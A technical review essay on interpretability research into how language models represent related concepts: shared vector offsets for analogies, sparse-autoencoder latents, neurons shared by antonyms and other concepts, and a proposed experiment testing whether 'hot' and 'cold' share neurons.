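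When "king" is excluded as an answer, the test can return "queen" just because it is close to "king". *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) gives the example of "scream" and "screaming", which are so similar that subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. Adding that difference to $b$ barely moves it, so the test returns the nearest neighbour of $b$, which may happen to be right. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) found that adding the offset typically moves $b$ too little to reach a different word, and that the difference between a singular and its plural is close to zero. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) reports that excluding the input words "drastically improves" the scores of word embeddings. As a safeguard, *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* proposes running each analogy backwards as well, because a shared offset works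 equally well in both directions, while a word's nearest neighbour often has a different nearest neighbour of its own.

The stricter version of the test, which allows the input words as answers, can also fail when a shared offset exists. In the earlier example with "hot" and "cold", each word was the sum of a topic, a polarity of length 1 and a word-specific part of length $u$. Two antonym pairs with the same polarity and unrelated word-specific parts have offsets with a cosine of $4/(4+2u^2)$, so the test fails once $u$ exceeds about 1.4. At $u = 3$, the cosine is only 0.18, but a later layer could still read the polarity of all four words exactly.

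### Parallelograms blurred by word length

A transformer's vector for a word also contains information unrelated to the relation being studied. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, encountered this problem when they searched Gemma 2 2B for parallelograms. They computed the difference between every pair of vectors and clustered the differences with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around shared averages. If the model had one direction per relation, each cluster should contain pairs with the same relation. Rescaling the differences to equal length before clustering also finds *trapezoids*, in which two differences are parallel but have different lengths.

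This search found mostly noise among the decoder vectors of SAE latents. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's activations for word pairs with known relations, such as countries and their capitals, in an early layer where many latents correspond to a single token. Even these pairs were typically far from forming parallelograms or trapezoids, and Li and colleagues note that other researchers have found the same for man, woman, king and queen. At layer 0, the first principal component of the differences between paired words' activations mostly reflected the difference in word length.

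A made-up example shows how much this can lower the cosine. Suppose the step from a country to its capital has length 1, and each extra letter adds 0.5 along a perpendicular direction. Finland to Helsinki is then $(1, 0.5)$ and Switzerland to Bern is $(1, -3.5)$. The cosine of the two steps is −0.18, even though their country-to-capital parts are identical. If we remove the word-length direction, the cosine becomes 1.

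Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds directions that separate groups widely relative to the spread within each group. Each group contained the differences for one relation. After the projection, the differences formed much tighter clusters, and Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern came much closer to forming a trapezoid. The relations were easier to separate at layer 12 than in early layers.

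Tight clusters are weak evidence here, because LDA is told in advance which pairs belong together. If there are fewer pairs than dimensions, some projection will usually collapse any grouping, even a random one, into tight clusters. A better test would be to apply the projection to pairs that weren't used to find it. The improvement is also in the model's activations, so it doesn't show that the SAE's dictionary contains parallelograms.

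In an SAE for layer 12, latents that fired within the same blocks of 256 tokens tended to have similar decoder vectors. Latents for mathematics and code, for instance, lay in the same region. Groups based on joint firing matched groups based on direction 954 standard deviations better than they did with shuffled labels. Related latents were therefore near each other, as the co-occurrence view predicts, but there was no sign that the offsets between them were equal.

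*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) gives better evidence for shared offsets in activations. It filters the activations of Llama 2 7B through the weights of attention heads that copy a word's meaning. Analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing are then correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unfiltered activations. Because the filter uses the model's own weights, it is less likely than LDA to create the pattern itself. Heads that copy the literal token give a different subspace, where analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing hold. The offsets for different relations may therefore be parallel in different subspaces, which would make them hard to find in the full vector.

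### Networks that learn a shared offset

To see how a network comes to have such an offset, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on an invented world with two groups of ten entities. Every entity has a labelled relation to every other entity in its group, and the labels match between the groups, so if A1 has relation 57 to A2, then B1 has relation 57 to B2. A special token $f$ means "the counterpart of", so B1 should follow the sequence A1, $f$. They left some of these counterpart facts out of training, so the network could work them out only from the matching relations. By default, they held out 10% of ten such facts, or one new analogy per run, but they also varied the percentage and the number of facts.

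The networks first memorised the training facts, then learned to chain two relations, and learned the analogies last. The analogies were also the most fragile. Networks didn't learn them when there were only 100 relation labels, or when the researchers held out 90% of the counterpart facts or removed too many of the relations within each group. With 1,000 labels, a network learned the analogies and later lost them. Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 sped up learning, but a value of 1 prevented it.

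Minegishi and colleagues explain the successful networks by an addition. The attention head copies information about the source entity to the position of $f$, where the residual stream already contains the vector for $f$, so that

$$e_{\text{target}} \approx e_{\text{source}} + f.$$

The cosine between $f$ and the step from source to target rose with the probability of the right answer. Since $f$ is the same for every entity, it is a shared offset. The co-occurrence view roughly predicts this, because counterparts appear next to the same relation labels. However, the design also makes addition likely, because the relation has its own token and the network has only one layer.

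The evidence is less direct for large models. Minegishi and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B and 9B prompts that described two small groups with matching relations. In the later layers, the *Dirichlet energy*, which is the sum of squared distances between counterparts, fell while the probability of the right answer rose. But the energy falls whenever counterparts move closer together, whether or not the offsets between them are parallel. For example, ten offsets of length 2 give an energy of 40 (counting each pair once) whether they point the same way or in different directions. However, two-dimensional plots of Gemma 2 2B show the groups lining up at layer 21 but not at layer 7. The researchers acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational.

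Offsets are much more reliable when an input consists of interchangeable parts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In their analogies, shortened here to three numbers, (2 1 7) − (3 1 0) + (3 5 0) should equal (2 5 7). The correct sequence ranked first 99.2% of the time, even though the input sequences were allowed as answers. In the embedding model ModernBERT, replacing one subject with another changed the vectors of different sentences in much the same way, with a cosine of 0.89 between the changes.

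They explain this by describing the vector as a sum over positions, where each term combines a position with what fills it, so everything that stays the same cancels in the subtraction. This case is easier than king and queen because the same word replaces the same other word each time, whereas the model would first have to split king and queen into parts.

### Rotation instead of addition

Many embedding models give every sentence a vector of length 1, so the vectors all lie on a sphere, and adding an offset to one moves it off the sphere. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) therefore treats changes such as negation as movements along the sphere.

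Freenor and Alvarez's method, RISE, finds the arc on a sphere from a sentence's vector to the vector of its negated version. It then rotates the sphere so that the original sentence lands on a fixed reference point, and records the arc's direction and length there. The average over many sentence pairs is a prototype for negation. To predict the vector of a new sentence's negation, RISE rotates the prototype back to that sentence and follows the arc. They tested negation, politeness and conditional phrasing in seven languages and three embedding models, and scored each prediction by its cosine similarity with the vector of the actual changed sentence.

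| Method | Grammatical pairs (BLiMP) | Pairs related in meaning (SICK) | Transfer between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Average change, without RISE's alignment step | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| One rotation for all sentences | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

RISE does hardly any better than the average change, which is the closest method here to a shared offset, although Freenor and Alvarez compute that average on the sphere too. The single rotation in the last row is the most literal version of the idea that a relation is a rotation, and it transferred worst between languages.

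The near-tie is not very surprising, because addition and rotation are almost the same operation when the change is modest and RISE's alignment step has little effect. If we add an offset of length 0.5 at a right angle to a vector of length 1 and rescale the result to length 1, the vector turns by 26.6 degrees. Moving it 0.5 along the unit sphere turns it by 28.6 degrees. The alignment step has little effect if the prototype is nearly at a right angle to the sentence's vector, as unrelated directions in a thousand dimensions usually are.

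The high scores may also be partly due to the sentences being similar from the start, as "scream" and "screaming" are. Returning the original sentence unchanged would be a useful baseline.

### Concepts made of shared attributes

Parallel offsets can exist in the activations even when an SAE's dictionary doesn't show them. Suppose a model has a thousand animal features in a subspace of fifty dimensions, and each dimension stands for an attribute such as size, furriness or age. In a simple version, each animal's direction is a list of fifty plus and minus signs, divided by $\sqrt{50}$ to give it length 1. If the elephant and rhino directions have the same sign for 40 of the 50 attributes, their cosine is $(40-10)/50 = 0.6$. The elephant direction is just the sum of an elephant's attributes, with no separate elephant component.

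Different parts of the model can use different descriptions of this subspace. One circuit might look up facts about elephants by taking the dot product with the elephant direction. Another might read only the size attribute, which it could also use for houses. The animal features alone account for the activation, and so do the attributes alone, so summing all 1,050 features would count it twice.

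If only the fifty attributes counted as real features, the elephant lookup would be hard to recognise, because it would appear as fifty separate connections. One could argue for counting only the attributes because the model can't represent an elephant without them, but it can approximately represent a tiny elephant by adding "tiny" to "elephant". The two overlap by only about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14.

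If cow and calf differ only in age, and so do sheep and lamb, the two offsets are exactly equal. But each is only $2/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.28, long, and cow and calf have a cosine of 0.96. An SAE with a single latent halfway between cow and calf would miss only 2% of either one's squared length. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs missed up to 35% of the variance, so an SAE could easily lose an offset of this size. If the SAE learned the attributes instead, age would have its own latent, but cow, calf, sheep and lamb would not, so there would be no parallelogram of latents.

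### Sparse autoencoders that learn combinations

An SAE can also learn combinations of features instead of the individual features. In one experiment, researchers trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues on inputs that always contained one feature from each of two pairs, which we can think of as two shapes and two colours. The network stored the two shapes in opposite directions along one line and the two colours in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. The researchers then trained SAEs on the network's two-dimensional activations, and most of the SAEs' latents stood for combinations such as "red circle".

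In the first version, the shape and the colour always had the same strength. Readers objected that the data contained only four kinds of input, so nothing in them made "red" more basic than "red circle". In the second version, the strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned combinations even more consistently.

The penalty on latent activations probably explains this. If the shape has strength $s$, the colour has strength $c$ and all directions have length 1, separate latents have a total activation of $s + c$. Latents for the combinations lie on the diagonals and have a total of $\sqrt{2}\max(s, c)$. When $s = c = 1$, the total is 1.41 for combinations and 2 for separate latents. If the strengths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average totals are 0.94 and 1, so combinations still have a slightly lower penalty. The advantage disappears if shapes often occur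 without a colour, because the total for a shape alone is $s$ with separate latents but $1.41s$ with combinations. "King" favours combinations because it always comes with both royalty and gender.

Latents that stand for combinations of attributes can still form parallelograms. If an SAE has latents for red circle, green circle, red square and green square, the step from red to green is the same for both shapes. But no latent stands for "green" alone, so someone who reads only the list of latents would miss the shared attribute. If the SAE has latents for only some of the combinations and for some single attributes, as happened in one run of the first version, a search for parallelograms may find none.

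Zhang and McCoy's account gives another reason why such a search could fail. Suppose an SAE has separate latents for "actor" and "chef" as subjects and as objects. On their account, each latent combines a word with a role. If the final linear map preserves angles, the cosine between the actor-to-chef offset for subjects and the same offset for objects equals the cosine between the two role vectors. So if the role vectors are at right angles, the two offsets are too, and the four latents don't form a parallelogram even though their structure is perfectly regular.

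### Which relations can share an offset

Some relations can't have a shared offset. "Hot" and "cold" are antonyms of each other, and the offset from "hot" to "cold" is the exact opposite of the offset from "cold" to "hot", so the two can be equal only if both are zero. Adding the same offset to "dog" and "cat" can't give "animal" both times unless "dog" and "cat" have the same vector. A shared offset is possible only if the relation runs one way and each word has its own partner, as with countries and capitals.

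The results for different relations mostly fit this. Capitals and verb endings do fairly well in Llama 2 7B after filtering. Grammatical pairs passed Park and colleagues' test of a shared direction, while thing–part pairs failed it. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) compared six relations in three types of language model. The models captured the properties of asymmetric relations only moderately well, but better than those of symmetric relations. The two sides of an asymmetric relation also tended to occupy different regions.

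If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, the step from France to Ottawa points in roughly the same direction as the step from Japan to Rome, even though both pairs are mismatched. *Analogies minus analogy test* therefore distinguishes *offset concentration*, where the steps between two classes are similar, from *pairing consistency*, where the steps between correct partners are more similar than those between mismatched ones.

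Suppose the centres of the two regions are 3 apart and all the parts are at right angles to each other. In the first row of the table, each country shares a part of length 2 with its capital, and each word also has an unrelated part of length 1. In the second row, countries and capitals share nothing, and each word has an unrelated part with a squared length of 5, so the words are as spread out as in the first row. The table gives the cosine between the steps of two separate pairs.

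| | Correct pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each capital shares a part with its country | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Two clusters only | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Two clusters are enough to produce a cosine of 0.47, even in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the evidence for a shared offset is the difference between 0.82 and 0.47.

One could also test this through the model's behaviour, by averaging the country-to-capital offset over some countries and adding it to the activation for a country left out of the average. The model should name that country's capital if the offset is shared, but should only become more likely to name capitals in general if countries and capitals just form two clusters.

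## Which concepts share neurons

Suppose the 100 neurons that respond most strongly to "hot" and the 100 that respond most strongly to "cold" have 20 in common. The model may treat hot and cold as related, or those 20 neurons may respond strongly to every word. To tell which, a researcher has to know how many neurons two unrelated concepts would share.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons. If both lists were random, each neuron on the first list would have a probability of 100/14,336 of being on the second, so on average the lists would share

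$$\frac{100 \times 100}{14{,}336} \approx 0.7$$

neurons. About half of all random pairs would share at least one neuron, but only about 0.6% would share four or more. In a study of 1,000 pairs of concepts, that still leaves about six pairs with four or more shared neurons, so a few striking examples prove very little.

Neurons that are active on all text raise the baseline much further. If 20 of them are active enough to appear on every concept's list, any two concepts share at least those 20, and chance adds only about 0.4 more on average. The simplest fix is to rank neurons by how far their activation differs from its average over ordinary text. Measuring pairs of unrelated concepts in the same way is a useful check on whether the fix has worked.

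The number of shared neurons also limits the angle between two concepts. If each concept raises exactly 100 neurons by the same amount, the cosine between their patterns is the number of shared neurons divided by 100. Fifty shared neurons give a cosine of 0.5, and the 0.7 expected by chance give 0.007. If concepts can also lower neurons, 50 shared neurons allow any cosine from −0.5 to 0.5. A count of shared neurons should therefore record whether the two concepts move each one in the same direction.

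### What the three views imply for neurons

Toy models of interference suggest that the most prevalent and important features should get their own neurons, while rarer or less important ones share, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). As with directions, features should share neurons only if they seldom occur together, regardless of their meaning, so "hot" has no particular reason to share neurons with "cold".

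The co-occurrence view is about directions, but it extends to neurons because two concepts with overlapping directions in the MLP's hidden layer must have neurons in common. Words that appear in the same kinds of passage should share more neurons than unrelated words do, and mostly shift those neurons' activations the same way. On the axis view, "hot" and "cold" should also share neurons, but one word should raise the activations that the other lowers.

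If the interference view is right, the good–bad distinction would have a few dedicated neurons. It would instead be one of several influences on a great many neurons if the co-occurrence view or Kozlowski and Boutyline's version of the axis view is right.

### Why the activation function matters for opposites

Whether one neuron can represent both hot and cold depends on its activation function. Let $z$ be the neuron's *pre-activation*, the dot product (plus any bias) that goes into the activation function, and suppose $z$ is 1 for hot, 0 for neutral and −1 for cold.

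| Neuron | Hot | Neutral | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU with 1 added to $z$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.84 | 0 | −0.16 |
| SiLU | 0.73 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Gated, with the gate's output at 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An ordinary ReLU neuron can't distinguish cold from neutral, so the model needs a second neuron with the opposite input weights. A bias of 1 lets a single neuron make the distinction, but it turns a sparse feature into a dense one, because the neuron is then active on all text that has nothing to do with temperature.

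GELU and SiLU are smooth versions of ReLU. GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and SiLU computes $z/(1+e^{-z})$. Their outputs can be negative, with a minimum of about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU, but return towards zero as $z$ becomes more negative. A GELU neuron can therefore respond to a second pole, but only weakly, and its output is almost the same, about −0.05, at $z = -0.1$ and at $z = -2$.

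A gated neuron multiplies the output of an activation function by a second dot product, which can have any size and either sign. This makes it much easier for one neuron to represent both ends of an axis.

Without gates, a model can use two neurons whose input vectors are opposite and whose output vectors are opposite too. If the output vectors are $v$ and $-v$, the pair adds

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)\,v - \mathrm{GELU}(-z)\,v = z\,v$$

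to the residual stream. The two distortions cancel exactly, so the pair passes on the full signed value. The same identity holds for ReLU and SiLU. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, report that neurons with a recognisable function in GPT-2, a model with GELU neurons, often form antipodal pairs. This may be how models without gates represent some opposites, though a model gains little from two neurons that only copy a value it already has. Slightly different biases or weights would let the pair do something more useful.

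### A neuron for singular and plural

Subject-verb agreement provides a good example of one neuron with two poles. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) examines how Gemma 2B, a small gated model from Google, produces the correct verb form, such as "has" or "have". An attention head in layer 13 adds a signal along a single direction for whether the subject is singular or plural. The MLP in the same layer takes this signal as input, and a single neuron, number 2069, contributes most to the MLP's effect on the verb form.

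The dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights is positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one. When the neuron's activation is positive, it promotes "are" and "were" and suppresses singular forms. When its activation is negative, it promotes "is", "has" and "was" and suppresses plural forms. The neuron does the same for the Spanish verbs in the study. Adding the English direction for grammatical number to the head's output switched the model's preferred Spanish verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse.

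We would expect this on the axis view, but the case is a very favourable one. A verb has to be singular or plural, so a signed value can record the choice without losing information. The match is also imperfect, because some of the words the neuron promotes when negative are plural verbs in other languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose the neuron for its large effect on this task, so we can't infer how common such neurons are.

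The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes signed neurons from a 2015 study whose activations were positive at the beginning of a sentence, neutral in the middle and negative towards the end. One signed neuron was apparently enough to represent position in the sentence, which is a core concept, although the study predates transformers.

### What happens when negative values are removed

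Much research on neurons covers only the inputs that activate them most strongly, which would miss anything neurons do when their pre-activations are negative. Kong, Ning and colleagues (*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, 2025) tested whether negative pre-activations matter by setting them to zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. In the gated models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they did this to the input of the gate.

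They focused on neurons whose pre-activations have an unusual distribution over ordinary text. They rescaled each distribution to mean 0 and variance 1 and measured its Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution, which is roughly how far the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distributions for these *Wasserstein neurons* departed from the normal shape mostly on the negative side.

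Removing the negative pre-activations of the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, while doubling it in Qwen took 5%. The same change to an equal number of random neurons did far less damage. To match the damage from 1% of Wasserstein neurons, Kong and colleagues had to alter about 20% of the most normally distributed neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

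These effects are large for such a small change. SiLU never goes below −0.28, so the intervention only replaces gate outputs between −0.28 and 0 with 0. But the neuron multiplies the gate output by another number. If that number is 10, a gate output of −0.2 makes the neuron's activation −2, whereas an open gate would make it positive.

The damage was also mostly grammatical. Altering the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons greatly reduced accuracy on two tests that require the model to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Altering enough other neurons to produce the same perplexity left grammar largely intact. But on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension in Llama, altering the other neurons did more harm, except on TruthfulQA. It raised the average error by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the Wasserstein neurons.

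Kong and colleagues make a convincing case that models use the negative side of their neurons, but a much weaker case that the two sides represent opposites. They also examined which pairs of similar inputs a Wasserstein neuron separates most. In nearly every layer of Pythia 1.4B, at least 30% of those pairs had two negative pre-activations. A neuron that distinguishes two function words by giving one a slightly negative value and the other a very negative one isn't using zero as the midpoint of an axis. In Llama, pairs with one positive and one negative value were the most common. That fits the axis view better, but separating similar inputs is still different from representing antonyms.

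### Neurons that seem to have one concept

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that represent a single feature. They used *sparse probing*, which trains a classifier to detect a feature from at most $k$ neurons. If a probe with $k = 1$ works well, one neuron is enough to detect the feature. They tested over 100 features, such as a text's language and a word's part of speech, in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

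In early layers, many features needed a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated things. For instance, one neuron responded to six unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to broad properties of a text, such as being in French or being Python code.

This fits the interference view's prediction for core concepts fairly well, because whether a text is in French affects every word of it, while a particular phrase matters only occasionally. However, the two kinds of feature also came from different layers, so something else about early layers could explain the sharing, such as the number of phrases they have to recognise.

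A neuron can also look dedicated to one concept because the test data omits the others it fires on. Suppose a neuron fires on all French text and on an equal amount of chemistry text. As a French detector, it has a recall of 1 (it misses no French) and a precision of 0.5 (half of what it flags is French). If the test set contains no chemistry, its measured precision rises to 1. Gurnee and colleagues therefore say that conclusive claims about dedicated neurons are not yet possible.

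### Overlap between classes of concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted shared units directly in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They used sets of labelled texts and words to find the 80 units with the highest average activation for each class, then divided the number of units on all the lists by the number on at least one. For nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the result was about 38% in Gemma 2 2B and 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents.

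The "neurons" here are coordinates of the vector that a transformer layer produces, not MLP neurons. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 of them. Four random lists of 80 would share only about 0.003 coordinates on average, while a result of 38% means that between 36 and 57 coordinates were on all four lists.

The overlap is far above chance, but we can probably learn little from it about nouns and verbs. A coordinate with a high value on all text appears on every list. In a set of news articles, for example, one coordinate had values between roughly 120 and 240 for world news, sport, business and science. Fereidouni and colleagues didn't exclude such coordinates, because they ranked coordinates by average activation without subtracting the average over all classes.

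Their comparison between datasets is more interesting. They repeated the count with a different rule for choosing the top units, and at its lowest threshold the shared percentages were:

| Classes | Number of classes | Gemma 2 2B | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 42% | 19% | 13% |
| News topics | 4 | 31% | 14% | 8% |
| Emotions | 6 | 37% | 15% | 7% |
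| Types of named entity | 7 | 24% | 4% | 1% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 12% | 1% | 1% |

Adding another class can only lower this percentage or leave it unchanged, yet the six emotions overlap more than the four news topics in Gemma itself. Emotions are arguably more closely related than sport and science, so this could be weak evidence that related concepts share more units, as the co-occurrence view suggests. However, the emotion texts may also be more alike in style and length, and the difference nearly disappears in the SAEs.

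A unit on every list can still distinguish the classes if its activations differ between them. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of a unit's activations between classes. Their score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It averaged 0.31–0.41 for the coordinates of Gemma, depending on the dataset, and 0.29–0.44 for those of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. SAE latents scored higher, at 0.39–0.71 in Gemma and 0.60–0.72 in DeepSeek-R1.

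Some of that advantage may come from the scoring rule, which gives a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one class. A latent that fires only a few times could meet this condition by luck. But the score seems to measure something useful, because it correlated at 0.77 with how well the researchers could suppress one class without affecting the others. That result came from methods that suppress a unit only over part of its range, so it matters in practice whether two concepts use different values of a shared unit.

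### How many neurons a task needs

Studying the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons can make a model look much more tangled than it is. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a *circuit*, a small set of units that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. The task was again choosing between singular and plural verbs.

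One test fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. A second test fixed only the circuit and checked whether the preference disappeared. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller than those made of neurons.

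The method handles neurons that are active on everything by keeping neurons outside the circuit at their averages instead of setting them to zero. A neuron that always contributes the same amount can therefore be left out of the circuit.

These 200 neurons are about 0.04% of the 458,752 in the model's 32 layers. Such a small circuit could hardly work if grammatical number were spread evenly over a whole layer, so a list of top neurons is a reasonable description of at least some concepts. Arora and colleagues found a similar result for a question that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, where small sets of neurons represented each step.

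All 200 neurons in the agreement circuit could also take part in other circuits, so the circuit's small size doesn't show that they are dedicated to agreement. Two random circuits of this size would share 0.09 neurons on average. That average could serve as a baseline for the overlap between the agreement circuit and circuits for verb tense or naming capitals, but it is a little too low if the circuits tend to use the same few layers.

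### Sharing by accident

Some neurons may represent several concepts by chance, rather than because the concepts are related or the model has too few neurons. Lecomte and colleagues call this *incidental polysemanticity*. At the start of training, every feature has small random weights on all neurons. If training favours using few neurons per feature, for example because of a penalty on total activation, each feature tends to end up on the neuron where its initial weight was largest. Sometimes this is the same neuron for two features.

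If 1,000 features were each assigned at random to one of 14,336 neurons, about 35 pairs of features would share a neuron, even though there are 14 times as many neurons as features. With as many features as neurons, about 26% of the neurons would have two or more features and 37% would have none.

Training could later separate some of these pairs. In a network like that of Elhage and colleagues, two features that rarely occur together interfere much only if their weights on a hidden unit have the same sign, so training would do little to separate pairs with opposite signs. About half of the accidental pairs would then remain as antipodal pairs of features with no particular relation in meaning. A neuron with unrelated features at its two poles is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked space.

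Researchers can estimate how much depends on chance by training the same model several times. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation they got after randomly rotating the other model's neurons.

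A neuron counted as having counterparts in the other models if its average excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model met this criterion, compared with about 4% in the small model. These neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron with a single feature. They included neurons for particular letters, for medical text and for position in the text. The pre-activations of most other neurons were roughly normally distributed.

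For most neurons, the random starting weights evidently have a large effect on which concepts share them. If the training text alone determined this, the same combinations should appear in every model, and far more neurons would have counterparts. The neurons that do have counterparts again include some for broad concepts, which fits the idea that those concepts get neurons of their own. The effect of the starting weights is consistent with the evidence that text determines the angles between concepts, because rotating a set of directions together changes which neurons they use but not the angles between them.

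### Splitting a neuron into its concepts

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) also look for the concepts that a single neuron combines, using only the model's weights. Their method, ROTATE, multiplies a neuron's weight vector $w$ by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the neuron stands for one concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to average, so the distribution of scores should have high kurtosis.

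ROTATE turns $w$ towards a nearby direction $v$ whose scores have a higher kurtosis, by minimising

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(v)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w),$$

where $\mathrm{Kurt}(v)$ is the kurtosis of the token scores for $v$. The last two terms keep $v$ close to the original neuron. The method then hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and starts again from $w$, so that it finds something else. After 50 rounds, it has 50 directions, which Avrahamy and colleagues call *vocabulary channels*.

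This procedure might create concepts that aren't in $w$. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector can have a cosine of 0.8 with a random $w$ and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen token's vector, about 38 times what one would expect by chance. So finding a channel with a few extreme tokens is weak evidence by itself that $w$ contains a concept.

Avrahamy and colleagues therefore had a language model describe each channel and write examples that fit the description. They counted a channel as faithful if these examples activated the neuron more than neutral ones did. Depending on the model and layer, 46–71% of the channels passed, compared with 33–49% of SAE latents matched to the neuron and 17–25% for a random baseline. Many channels are evidently real, but many others failed the test. The number of channels also doesn't estimate how many concepts a neuron has, because the researchers set the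 number of rounds.

One could use the method to find which concepts tend to share neurons, by comparing the similarity between faithful channels of the same neuron with the similarity between channels of different neurons in the same layer. The comparison should use how often the channels' concepts occur together in text rather than the angles between the channels, because all channels of a neuron have to stay close to the same $w$, which could make them look related.

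### A test for hot and cold

None of the overlap counts or circuits above compares antonyms with matched unrelated words. An experiment could take a few dozen antonym pairs and put both words of each pair into the same sentence, such as "The soup was hot" and "The soup was cold". For each word, it would measure how far each neuron's activation differs from its average over many other words in the same position, then list the 100 neurons that differ most in either direction. If the lists were random, a pair would share 0.7 neurons on average, half changing in the same direction and half in opposite directions. Over 50 pairs, an average of 1.1 shared neurons would be clearly above chance.

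Pairs of unrelated words with similar frequencies would show how many neurons words share in general. The experiment also needs related words that aren't opposites, such as "hot" and "humid", because antonyms might share neurons only because they share a topic. In the earlier example, where the topic part of "hot" and "cold" had length 3 and the polarity part had length 1, a neuron that reads only the topic would receive 3 from both words, while one that reads only the polarity would receive 1 and −1. The topic neurons would therefore dominate the lists even if the model had a perfect temperature axis.

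| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Antonyms share no more neurons than unrelated words | Interference |
| Antonyms share as many as other related words, mostly changing in the same direction | Co-occurrence |
| Antonyms share many more neurons that change in opposite directions than other related words do | Axis |

A more direct test for the polarity would subtract the average over many temperature words instead of the average over all words. Two words wouldn't be enough, because they always lie on opposite sides of their own average. If a neuron belongs to a temperature axis, its activation should also go up for "boiling" and down for "freezing", even if the researchers used neither word to choose it.

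The experiment should be run on several layers and on models trained from different random starts. Early and middle layers seem to differ in how much concepts share neurons. If antonyms share neurons in every model, but the shared neurons in one model have no counterparts in the others, the relation between the concepts is stable and only its location depends on the random start. Finally, one could hold the shared neurons at their average values and measure how well the model predicts words that depend on temperature. If this affects predictions equally in passages about heat and cold, but not in passages about humidity, the model is using those neurons for temperature.
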